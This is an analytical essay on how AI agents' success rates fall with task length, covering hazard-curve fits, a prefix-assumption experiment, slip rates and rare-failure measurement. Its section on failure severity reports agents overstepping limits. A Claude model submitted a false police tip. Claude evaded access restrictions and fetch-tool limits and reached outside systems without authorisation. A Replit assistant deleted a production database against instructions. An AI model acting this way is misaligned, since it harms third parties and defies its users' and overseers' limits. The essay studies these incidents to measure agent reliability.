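Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data the month before with the Weibull curve, which has one more adjustable number, the shape *k*:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}, \qquad \text{hazard} = \frac{k}{s}\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{k-1}$$

Here *s* sets the time scale. When *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. When *k* is above 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does for ageing machines, and when *k* is below 1, it falls. Hamilton found values of *k* between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Each time *t* doubles, the hazard drops by about a quarter if *k* is 0.6 and by about a third if *k* is 0.37.

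A lower shape parameter makes the success curve more gradual. For an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon and a shape parameter of 0.6, the Weibull curve gives 74% success on 15-minute tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks, compared with 84% and 6% in the half-life model. The Weibull agent's 80% horizon is nine minutes, compared with 19 in the half-life model.

Ord was persuaded because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as one without it. The Weibull fitted slightly worse than METR's logistic curve, which also has two parameters. The two curves differ greatly at the extremes, where there are few data. For example, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance,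 but he concluded that nobody knows the 99% horizons.

He read the low shapes as showing that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. A natural explanation is that an agent fails early if it misunderstands the instructions or cannot get the software to run, while one that has worked correctly for an hour has probably understood what to do. If this reading were right, a long task would be riskiest at the beginning.

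### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

The same curve appears if no task's hazard falls over time but some tasks are riskier per minute than others. METR's data don't measure any one task at several lengths. The points for 15 minutes and four hours come from different tasks, so a curve through them reflects both changes in hazard during a task and differences between tasks.

Suppose half of the tasks at every length are routine programming, on which an agent has a half-life of four hours. The other half require it to operate an awkward web page, and its half-life on those is 15 minutes. The hazard is constant within each task.

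| Human time | Success on programming tasks | Success on web-page tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent hazard per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.5% |
| 15 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% | 1.8% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 6% | 45% | 0.6% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 0.3% |
| 4 hours | 50% | almost 0 | 25% | 0.3% |

The apparent hazard falls to less than a quarter of its starting value within an hour. The agent's successes at short lengths include many web-page tasks, where its risk is high, while nearly all of its successes at longer lengths are programming tasks, where its risk is low. Fitting a single curve to the column for all tasks gives a 50% horizon of 45 minutes and an 80% horizon of 10 minutes, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.9. Someone might conclude from this curve that the agent becomes steadier as it works, which is false for every task in the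 collection.

The effect is general. In a mixture of constant hazards, the apparent hazard at time *t* is the average λ among the tasks still free of failure, and it changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{E}[\lambda \mid \text{no failure by } t] = -\text{Var}[\lambda \mid \text{no failure by } t]$$

A variance cannot be negative, so the apparent hazard stays level if all remaining tasks have the same λ and falls otherwise. *A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020) credits Proschan with introducing this effect in 1963.

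Ord had already raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. He noted that some tasks may be easier than others per unit of time. The curve for the whole suite would then average several exponentials and show a declining hazard, even if the hazard were constant within every task. His February post does not discuss this.

### What the curve says about hazards inside a task

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the ambiguity affects every logistic curve of METR's kind with a slope of 1 or less. Each such curve is exactly a mixture of constant hazards. Ruiqi Zhao, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, derived this from older mathematical results, and the case β = 1 needs only one line of calculus. Let the hazard λ differ from task to task and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/*h*. The average success rate over all tasks of length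 *t* is then

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, h e^{-h\lambda}\, d\lambda = \frac{h}{h+t} = \frac{1}{1+t/h}$$

which is METR's formula with β = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's curve, which has a slope of about 1, would look the same if every task had a constant hazard, with a half-life of 59 minutes on the median task, more than six hours on the most forgiving tenth of tasks and less than 18 minutes on the least forgiving tenth.

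For slopes below 1, the proof uses a theorem of Sergei Bernstein. A function that starts at 1 is a mixture of decaying exponentials exactly when it is positive, its first derivative is negative or zero, its second is positive or zero, and the signs keep alternating for all higher derivatives. The logistic success curve has this property when β is at most 1, and a Weibull curve has it when *k* is at most 1, as in all of Hamilton's fits. If β is above 1, the curve's hazard rises at first, which no mixture of constant hazards can produce.

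Zhao then used a more general model to ask which other hazards could produce a given curve. All tasks share a Weibull shape *k*, and each task has its own multiplier that raises or lowers its hazard throughout. The multipliers have the same distribution at every task length. A logistic curve of slope β can come from a within-task shape *k* if and only if *k* is at least β. Mixing tasks with different multipliers can only flatten the curve, so the curve's slope gives a lower limit on *k* but no upper limit.

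A measured slope of 0.8 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls during each task (*k* = 0.8), stays constant (*k* = 1) or rises quickly (*k* = 2). In this model, a slope of 1 rules out a falling hazard, and a slope above 1 means that the hazard rises. A slope of 1 makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, so readers can check the slope from METR's two published horizons. The Weibull fits have the same limitation, because a fitted shape of 0.6 shows only that the within-task shape is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated an agent with a constant hazard on tasks of varying riskiness, the fitted shape was 0.53, lower than the shapes Hamilton found for leading models.

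The flattening formula for scattered difficulties roughly estimates how much the tasks would have to differ. With a constant hazard, each task has a slope of about 1.2. Lowering this to the shared 0.84 takes a standard deviation in difficulty of about 1.5 on the natural-log scale, which is a factor of a little over four. If the within-task shape is 2, each task has a slope of about 2.4, and the factor is nearly seven. Errors in METR's human times are at most a factor of three, which would supply only about half of the variance required under a constant hazard. So unless the hazard falls during a task, the tasks must differ considerably in how risky they are for the agent.

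Running the same task repeatedly narrows the range of possible shapes, because it shows how much of the variation comes from the tasks themselves. But inferring what happens during a task from any such estimate requires a further assumption.

### The prefix assumption

The half-life model treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task followed by another hour of work. It assumes that the first hour is as hard as it would be if the task ended there. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption, and all the hazard models above rely on it when they describe what happens during a task.

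Results recorded only at the end of each task usually cannot show whether the hazard, the chance of failing at the next step, is constant within a task. Suppose an agent completes 90% of ten-step tasks and 70% of twenty-step tasks. At least two explanations fit these results. The hazard may rise during the longer task, so that the agent gets through the first ten steps 90% of the time and the next ten 78% of the time (0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 0.7). Or the hazard may be constant within each task but higher in longer ones, so that the agent gets through each half of the twenty-step task 84% of the time (0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.7).

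Zhao proved that this holds generally. As long as success falls with length, one can draw a single declining curve through the results and treat each shorter task as the beginning of the longer ones, whatever happens in the early steps. No statistical method that uses only final outcomes can then show whether that assumption is true. Final outcomes contradict it only in special cases, such as when an agent does better on the longer version.

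Testing the assumption requires recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed point within the task, called a checkpoint. In the example, 90% of runs on the twenty-step tasks would still be correct after step ten under one account, and 84% under the other.

### The same steps in shorter and longer tasks

Zhao ran this test on a chain of simple arithmetic. The model receives a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step it multiplies the current number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other. Starting from 2, for example, it might multiply by 3 and add 1 to get 7, then multiply by 1 and add 2 to get 9. Every value stays between 0 and 9, so the numbers never become harder to handle. A program can check every step. The 24-step version of each problem is the first 24 steps of the 48-step version.

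Zhao ran four experiments, each with 100 new problems and eight runs per problem at each length. Three used Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and one used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Both models could reason in writing before they answered. Zhao preregistered the experiments by fixing the design and main analysis before seeing any results, but did not deposit the plans in an outside registry. The second experiment used two settings for temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are.

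| Experiment | Lengths compared | Loss of accuracy on the shared first steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | 24 and 48 steps | 15.5 points | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| 2. Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | 24 and 48 steps | 14.0 points | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| 2. Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | 24 and 48 steps | 12.8 points | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| 3. Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | 24 and 48 steps | 9.5 points | 5.1 to 14.1 |
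| 4. gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 steps | 31.5 points | 26.0 to 36.7 |

In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task stopped there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The model did worse in the longer version on 65 of the 100 problems, better on 17 and the same on 18. The prefix assumption failed in every experiment and for both models.

With the recommended settings, Qwen3-8B did about equally well on the early steps at both task lengths, but a gap opened towards step 24. Among runs that were correct through step 18, 1.8% had an error in steps 19 to 24 when the task ended there, compared with 13.4% when it continued. gpt-oss-20b made more errors in the longer task well before the end of the shorter one. On steps 25 to 30, its failure rate was 1.6% in the 48-step version and 7.2% in the 96-step version.

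In a longer task, the prompt contains longer lists and the model has to produce more values. To separate the two effects, Zhao gave the models long lists but asked only for the values in the first half. For Qwen3-8B, longer lists alone lowered the score by 11.5 points, while asking for more values lowered it by 1.3, which is indistinguishable from zero. The extra sentence telling the model where to stop seems to have helped slightly, which is why the total loss was only 9.5 points. The longer lists added just 144 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), which is tiny compared with the input lengths at which researchers usually look for problems. For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists accounted for 16.9 of the 31.5 points lost, about half, and asking for more values accounted for another 11.4.

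The reason longer lists reduce accuracy is less clear. The model may lose its place and read the wrong entry. In the 48-step tasks, 74 of the 100 first errors in steps 19 to 24 matched the result of using a coefficient one or two places from the correct one. But there are so few possible values that many of these matches are coincidences, and errors often matched entries five or six places away too. Longer lists also made Qwen3-8B write 1.4 times as much text, so the longer reasoning may cause the errors instead.

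The experiments also measured the hazard within problems of a single length, which does not require the prefix assumption. If the hazard is constant or falling, a model's chance of completing all 48 steps of a problem must be at least the square of its chance of completing the first 24. For Qwen3-8B, the average success rate over 48 steps was between 50 and 63 percentage points below the average of those squares. For gpt-oss-20b, the corresponding gap at 96 steps was 13 points. So on at least some problems, failures accumulated faster in the second half, whereas the Weibull fits had suggested the opposite for METR's tasks.

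Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate 24-step task, starting from the correct value at step 24. Its failure rate in each block of six steps dropped to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as when it did steps 1 to 24 as a complete task. The later steps were no harder in themselves. Restarting both shortened the lists and removed the model's earlier reasoning, and the experiment does not show which of these helped. The remedy also requires a verified value to restart from.

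These results show that the prefix assumption can be badly wrong. They come from two small models doing one kind of artificial arithmetic, and the size of the effect varied. Under the same conditions, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 of the short task was 1.8% in one set of problems and 5.4% in another. Nobody has run the same test on tasks like METR's, where longer tasks may begin with more files and longer instructions. If they do, the agent faces a harder start as well as more work, and a curve based on final outcomes makes the hazard appear to rise faster during a task than it does.

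### Noise that builds up with length

Raju and Netrapalli (2026) offer an explanation for the growing hazard in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They tested three larger models on eight repetitive tasks, including addition, list reversal and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Zhao took the chain of arithmetic from their work. If each output token had an independent chance *r* of being wrong, accuracy would be (1 − *r*) raised to the power of the number of output tokens. This is the half-life model with tokens in place of minutes, and Raju and Netrapalli report that it does not fit their data well.

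Their alternative starts from attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides which earlier tokens matter for the next one. Each step of these tasks depends on only a few tokens, but the model gives a little weight to irrelevant ones as well. The resulting small errors add up as the input grows. The output stays correct until the accumulated error is large enough to make a wrong token win. If *c* is the length of the task, the predicted accuracy is

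$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\int_0^{\,q/(2rc^2)} x^{q/2-1}e^{-x}\,dx$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which makes the result a probability between 0 and 1. The number *r* now measures the noise, and *q* is roughly the number of wrong answers that compete with the right one. The formula gives a plateau near 100% followed by a steep fall.

For DeepSeek R1 on the arithmetic chain, the fitted values *r* = 0.0005 and *q* = 2.8 give an accuracy of 99.8% at 20 steps, 71% at 40 and 20% at 80. A constant hazard that also gave 71% at 40 steps would give 84% at 20 and 50% at 80. Between 40 and 80 steps, the slope of Raju and Netrapalli's curve is more than 3, several times the slope of METR's curves. So when tasks differ only in length, accumulating error produces a sharp fall in accuracy and cannot by itself explain a gradual one.

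The formula fitted nearly all of the 24 combinations of task and model, which were tested with about 200,000 prompts in total. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, and the formula fitted when they made the model follow one fixed method. They also raised accuracy in multiplication by having a model label each digit with its position, which makes the relevant digits easier to pick out.

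In this account, the error depends on the particular numbers in the problem, not on temperature. A failure that looks random across many problems may therefore recur whenever the model attempts the same one. The account also implies that the prefix assumption can fail, because longer lists contain more irrelevant tokens, which can disturb steps the model would otherwise get right.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes a similar build-up with a simpler formula: the chance of an error at step *d* is ε₀ + γ*d*/*L*. Here ε₀ is the initial error rate, γ sets how fast the rate grows, and *L* is the number of steps over which the model can still keep track of its own earlier results. The sum of these chances over a task of *d* steps includes a term proportional to *d*², so doubling the task's length reduces the success rate to less than its square.

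### Errors that lead to more errors

A model's earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Without written reasoning, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

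With a constant accuracy *p* per step, a model would have an even chance of completing ln 0.5/ln *p* steps without an error. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy per step can make a model capable of much longer tasks. But Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong, so carrying old errors forward does not fully explain the fall.

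To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, most of the models tested did somewhat worse than at the start, which must be an effect of length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters remained nearly perfect. But the more errors the history contained, the worse every model did, including the largest. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

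Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. In their reasoning, these models did not refer back to their old answers. For models without such reasoning, removing older turns from the input helped. Telling them to check their previous total had mixed results because they made mistakes in the checking too.

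Self-conditioning is different from the effect Zhao measured. Zhao counted only the first error in each run, so earlier wrong answers could not have caused that effect. In a task where a single error means failure, self-conditioning does not change the success rate, because it begins only after the run has failed. It matters in tasks where an agent can still recover from an error.

Most agent tasks are of that kind. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports an experiment in ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores through text commands. Inserting one failed action and its error message into the agent's history lowered success by four to five percentage points compared with a matched history, and inserting three lowered it by eight to nine. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar pattern in repeated runs of Toolathlon, a benchmark for using software tools. With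 model and task held fixed, a tool call that departed from the usual sequence was associated with a 22.7-point increase in the chance that the next call would also depart from it. Such comparisons need to hold the task fixed because harder tasks cause both more errors and more failures, which can make errors look more damaging than they are.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes a three-state model in which a run is clean, contains an error, or has failed. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of introducing an error at each step. While the error is present, the agent has a 20% chance per step of fixing it and a 5% chance of failing. One error in five is then fatal, and over a long run the hazard settles at about 0.4% per step. If the chance of fixing an error drops to 5%, half of all errors are fatal and the hazard settles at about 0.9%, even though the agent introduces errors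 at the same rate.

*When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60% of runs where they recovered from every error, 18% where they recovered from only some, and 21% where they recovered from none. Some of this difference may arise because errors are easier to fix in easier tasks. But the low figure for partial recovery suggests that one remaining error is often enough to prevent success.

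Recovery also affects how the hazard changes during a run. In the three-state model, the hazard starts at zero, because a run must contain an error before it can fail, and then rises to its long-run level. It rises even though the chances of making, fixing and failing from an error are all constant, and this makes the success curve steeper than the half-life model's. For the hazard to fall, the agent would have to make fewer errors or get better at fixing them as it worked. There is some evidence that agents can get better at fixing errors. In *When to Intervene?*, an agent that had recovered from one error recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 48% of later errors of other types.

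## Rare slips on easy tasks

An agent that can do a task may still fail it occasionally, for example by misreading a file name or stopping before it has saved its work. In the simplest model of such slips, every run has the same small chance of one, however long or hard the task is. The half-life model instead assumes a constant hazard over time, so longer tasks fail more often. Under that model, an agent with a 12-hour horizon fails 0.1% of one-minute tasks and 1.4% of 15-minute tasks. If the agent also slips in 2% of its runs, its failure rate rises by about two percentage points at both lengths, and its success rate approaches 98% instead of 100% as tasks get shorter.

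### A curve with a ceiling

To allow for slips, multiply METR's formula by the highest success rate the agent can reach:

$$p(t) = (1-\lambda)\times\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here λ is the slip rate, not the hazard, which is usually written with the same letter. The agent avoids a slip with probability 1 − λ, and to succeed it must also be able to do the task. The success rate at *h* is now (1 − λ)/2, so *h* is slightly longer than the 50% horizon, but the difference is negligible for small slip rates.

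The formula comes from psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli. In a typical experiment, a person has to say which of two displays contains a faint pattern. Someone who blinks at the wrong moment has to guess, however strong the pattern was. Psychophysicists call this a lapse. In 2001, Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, wrote the observer's success rate as

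$$\psi(x) = \gamma + (1-\gamma-\lambda)\,F(x)$$

where *x* is the strength of the stimulus, *F* is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, γ is the success rate from guessing alone and λ is the lapse rate. With two displays to choose from, γ is 1/2. An agent can hardly guess its way to a working program, so γ is close to 0 for most of METR's tasks, and the formula then has the same form as the one for agents.

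*An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model* (Barton and Lord, 1981) also added a ceiling, to a psychometric model that already had parameters for difficulty, discrimination and guessing. The ceiling improved the fit in only two of the four data sets and generally left the students' ability estimates unchanged. *Item Discrimination, Guessing and Carelessness Asymptotes* describes this ceiling as "item-specific" carelessness, meaning that it belongs to the question. For instance, a badly laid-out question may trip up even the best students. In the formula for agents, the ceiling instead belongs to the agent and is the same for every task.

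### How slips flatten a fit without a ceiling

METR's formula has no ceiling below 100%, so it can fit failures on easy tasks only with a shallower slope. Suppose an agent has *h* = 60 minutes and a slope of β = 2, but also slips in 3% of its runs, whatever the task's length. It completes 97% of one-minute tasks and 48.5% of one-hour tasks. Fitting METR's formula to those two points gives a slope of only 0.86.

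| Human time | Same agent without slips | Agent with 3% slips | Curve without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | almost 100% | 97% | 97% |
| 4 minutes | 99.6% | 97% | 91% |
| 15 minutes | 94% | 91% | 76% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 6% | 22% |

The curve without a ceiling puts the agent's success rate much too low on 15-minute tasks and much too high on four-hour tasks. Slips can only turn successes into failures, so they never help an agent with tasks beyond its usual range. If the suite contains many four-hour tasks, the agent's failures on them will steepen the fitted curve. But if an agent passes nearly everything in the suite, few results contradict the shallow curve.

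A few slips can have this effect because of how the fit scores each result. METR chooses the *h* and β that maximize the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the curve gives to the observed passes and fails. The logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number, so a failure on a task where the curve predicts near-certain success lowers the log-likelihood a lot.

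An agent with *h* = 12 hours has about a one in 500,000 chance of failing a one-minute task if the slope is 2, and a one in 53 chance if the slope is 0.6. A single such failure therefore shifts the odds between the two slopes by a factor of about 10,000 in favour of the shallow one. A success on a one-minute task favours the steep slope only very slightly, because success is very likely under both, so it would take about 480 successes to cancel the one failure. METR averages the runs of each task and gives less weight to tasks from large families, but this ratio stays the same for failures and successes of equal weight.

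Capping the success curve at 99.5% removes most of this effect. The steep curve then gives the failure a probability of at least 0.5%, whose natural logarithm is −5.3, and the failure is only about five times as likely under the shallow curve.

In an example from Wichmann and Hill, a single blink has this effect. An observer completed six blocks of about 50 trials, each at a different stimulus strength, and made no mistakes in the last block. When they added one wrong answer to that block, the slope of the fitted curve fell from 1.045 to 0.560. When they also fitted the lapse rate, the slope was 1.062.

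The example is extreme because the last block was much easier than the others. To measure the problem in ordinary experiments, Wichmann and Hill simulated 672,000 data sets with lapse rates between 0 and 5%. Fits that assumed no lapses underestimated the slope by up to 30%. The bias was worst in experiments with very easy trials. Collecting more data did not reduce the bias but narrowed the confidence interval around the wrong value, so in the largest experiments the true value was often outside the 95% interval.

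They recommend letting the fit choose a lapse rate between 0 and 6%, and write that an observer who lapses more often than that needs encouragement or possibly replacement. With enough trials, fitting the lapse rate this way nearly eliminated the bias in the slope. The estimates of the lapse rate itself remained poor, because lapses are rare and, on a hard trial, look the same as any other wrong answer. For agents too, a fitted ceiling is likely to be more useful for correcting the slope than for measuring how often they slip.

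### Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models able to solve hard problems failed some easy ones. Much stronger models still fail some easy problems, and in METR's data these failures noticeably affect the estimated time horizons.

In his note for METR, Barry changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes and refitted the curve. Although this improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. These horizons imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. With no failures on short tasks to fit, the curve became steeper, so it stayed high for longer but then crossed 50% sooner. The 50% horizon fell substantially only for Opus 4.6, probably because it was the model closest to the limit of the suite. Weaker models have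 more failures on long tasks, which constrain that end of the curve.

The experiment shows how strongly short tasks influence the fit, but the failures that Barry removed may not all have been slips. He also fitted a curve with a ceiling, which gives some indication of how many were. He set the ceiling at 99.5% because research on human reliability suggests that people fail trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts, though he says he did not consider the exact number carefully. His published results imply that this ceiling lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to about 11 hours, raises its 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to 77, and raises the slope only to about 0.65. So if slips explain most of the effect of the short tasks, Opus 4.6 must slip more often than once in 200 runs.

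Another of Barry's checks suggests that slips are only part of the explanation. If every task carries the same risk of a slip, some slips should occur on the 66 tasks that take people 30 seconds or less, where each would flatten the curve a lot. But leaving out those tasks changed the horizons by less than 10%, so the failures that flatten the curve are probably mostly on tasks that take people one to 15 minutes. Some of those tasks may be quick for a person but awkward for an agent, and others may be broken.

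METR's data do not settle whether there is a ceiling. When Barry tested the curves on task families he had left out of the fit, the curve with a ceiling predicted the results about as well as the standard curve.

### How often an agent fails and how much harm it does

A success curve shows how often an agent fails, but users also care about how much damage each failure does. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), agents' failures commonly have heavy-tailed severity, which means most are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Those few can account for most of the total damage.

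Suppose an agent makes a formatting mistake in one run in 20, which takes someone a minute to fix, and destroys data in one run in 10,000, which takes 1,000 hours to restore. Averaged over all runs, fixing the formatting mistakes takes three seconds per run and restoring the data takes six minutes. Eliminating every formatting mistake would raise the success rate from about 95% to 99.99%, but 99% of the repair time would remain.

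A harmful action can count as a success. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, as assigned. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, it submitted a form saying that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the tip marked as spam in the site's records. It had never reached them, and they learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, nearly 12 weeks later. Filling in a web form is an easy task, and a scoring program that checked only whether the agent had submitted the form would have recorded a pass.

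Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups Claude's unintended actions into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. Fortune quotes Anthropic's explanation that most were forms of "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. These differ from slips such as typing two digits in the wrong order. Their frequency probably depends on how often an agent meets an obstacle, so a slip rate measured on tasks without obstacles would not predict it. METR's *Documented AI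 Agent Incidents* grades the severity of 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

Some researchers now measure consistency and harm separately from accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

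To measure consistency, they averaged (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs on a task that succeed. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The measure is sensitive to slips, so an agent that fails 5% of its runs on a task scores only 0.81 on it over many runs.

Consistency was modest even in the newest models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. On GAIA, consistency usually rose or fell steadily from the easiest tasks to the hardest, depending on the model, rather than being highest at both extremes. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, many models did worse. Some failures on easy tasks may therefore come from the wording of the request, and repeating the same wording many times would not reveal them.

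A language model measured harm in the customer-service tasks by reading each run and looking for violations, such as a wrong refund or an unauthorised change to a booking. Each violation counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its severity. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average violation severity. The newest models violated the rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

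Rabanser and colleagues leave this safety score out of their overall measure of reliability because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. The safety score has a similar weakness. An agent with minor violations in 10% of its runs gets 0.975, the same score as an agent with severe violations in 2.5% of its runs. The score also counts the worst violation only four times as much as the mildest, though the real difference can be much larger. In one incident the paper cites, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

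### How many runs it takes to measure rare failures

Each model had only 130 runs on the customer-service tasks, which is too few to say much about rare, severe failures. If an agent fails with probability *p* in each independent run, it gets through *n* runs without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one at which this probability is 5%:

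$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Observing no failures in 130 runs rules out failure rates above about 2.3%. With 300 runs the limit is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. Showing that an agent destroys data in fewer than one run in 10,000 would take 30,000 runs in which it never does.

Comparing agents takes even more runs. If one agent slips in 1% of its runs and another in 0.5%, a standard calculation shows that you need about 4,700 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks usually wouldn't distinguish them, even though one makes twice as many mistakes.

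The 1% limit for 300 clean runs explains why Kwa, in his note for METR, asks for that many tasks in each band of human time. He warns that a suite without enough diversity may not include the kind of task the agent would fail in actual use. METR's older suite has only about 230 tasks in total. Running each task six times gives nearly 1,400 runs, but if an agent's failures depend on the task, the repeats add little information about tasks outside the suite.

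Faulty tasks account for a larger share of recorded failures as an agent's own slips become rarer. If an agent slips in 0.5% of its runs and 1% of tasks are faulty and reject correct work, about two-thirds of the recorded failures will come from the faulty tasks. Halving the agent's slip rate would reduce its recorded failure rate by only a sixth, from 1.5% to 1.25%. This is why Kwa also sets a strict limit on faulty tasks.

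Companies can also search records of past runs, which gives them a far larger sample. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The scan found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, or about one in 47,000 transcripts. A fourth incident turned up among transcripts the scan had missed.

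Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. All four occurred in tests from one evaluation partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet although it had been told it was in a simulation. Four in 481 million is less than one in 100 million, but that rate would be a misleading estimate of the risk because most of the transcripts probably offered no comparable opportunity. A rate of rare failures is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the runs that could have produced a failure.

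### Why nobody knows the 99% horizons

According to Kwa, some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are damaging and hard to spot. A 99% horizon would be more useful for such work than the 50% or 80% horizon, but estimates of it depend almost entirely on assumptions about the easy end of the curve. The table gives the 99% horizon of an agent whose 50% horizon is about 12 hours.

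| Slope β | Ceiling | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | none | 20 seconds |
| 0.84 | none | 3 minutes |
| 2 | none | 72 minutes |
| 2 | 99.5% | 51 minutes |
| 2 | 98.5% | does not exist |

Using the shared slope of 0.84 instead of Opus 4.6's own 0.6 changes the 99% horizon by a factor of nine.

The choice of formula adds to the uncertainty. Ord reported a twentyfold gap between the Weibull and logistic 99% horizons. The two curves can differ at 99% even if they agree exactly on the 50% and 80% horizons. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a logistic slope of 0.84, the logistic curve gives a 99% horizon of three minutes, while the matching Weibull curve gives one and a half minutes.

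More long tasks would help determine the slope, but finding out whether the curve has a ceiling requires many short tasks with reliable scoring. If an agent slips in more than 1% of its runs, it has no 99% horizon, even if it can do work that takes a person a month.

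## Tasks of the same length that differ in difficulty

Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length can flatten a success curve even if the agent never makes random errors. If the tasks fall into a few distinct types, the curve can also have a plateau, a range of lengths over which success hardly changes.

### How two steep curves make a shallow one

Suppose half of the tasks at every length are screen tasks, which require graphical software and on which the agent has a 50% horizon of 10 minutes. The other half are coding tasks, on which its horizon is 10 hours. If both types have a steep slope of 2, METR's formula gives an average success rate of

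$$\bar p(t)=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+(t/10)^2}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+(t/600)^2}$$

with *t* in minutes. At 30 minutes, the agent completes 10% of the screen tasks and 99.8% of the coding tasks, which averages 55%.

| Human time | Screen tasks | Coding tasks | Average | Single curve with slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | almost 100% | 99% | 94% |
| 5 minutes | 80% | almost 100% | 90% | 84% |
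| 10 minutes | 50% | almost 100% | 75% | 78% |
| 30 minutes | 10% | almost 100% | 55% | 64% |
| 1 hour | 3% | 99% | 51% | 54% |
| 4 hours | almost 0 | 86% | 43% | 33% |
| 10 hours | almost 0 | 50% | 25% | 22% |
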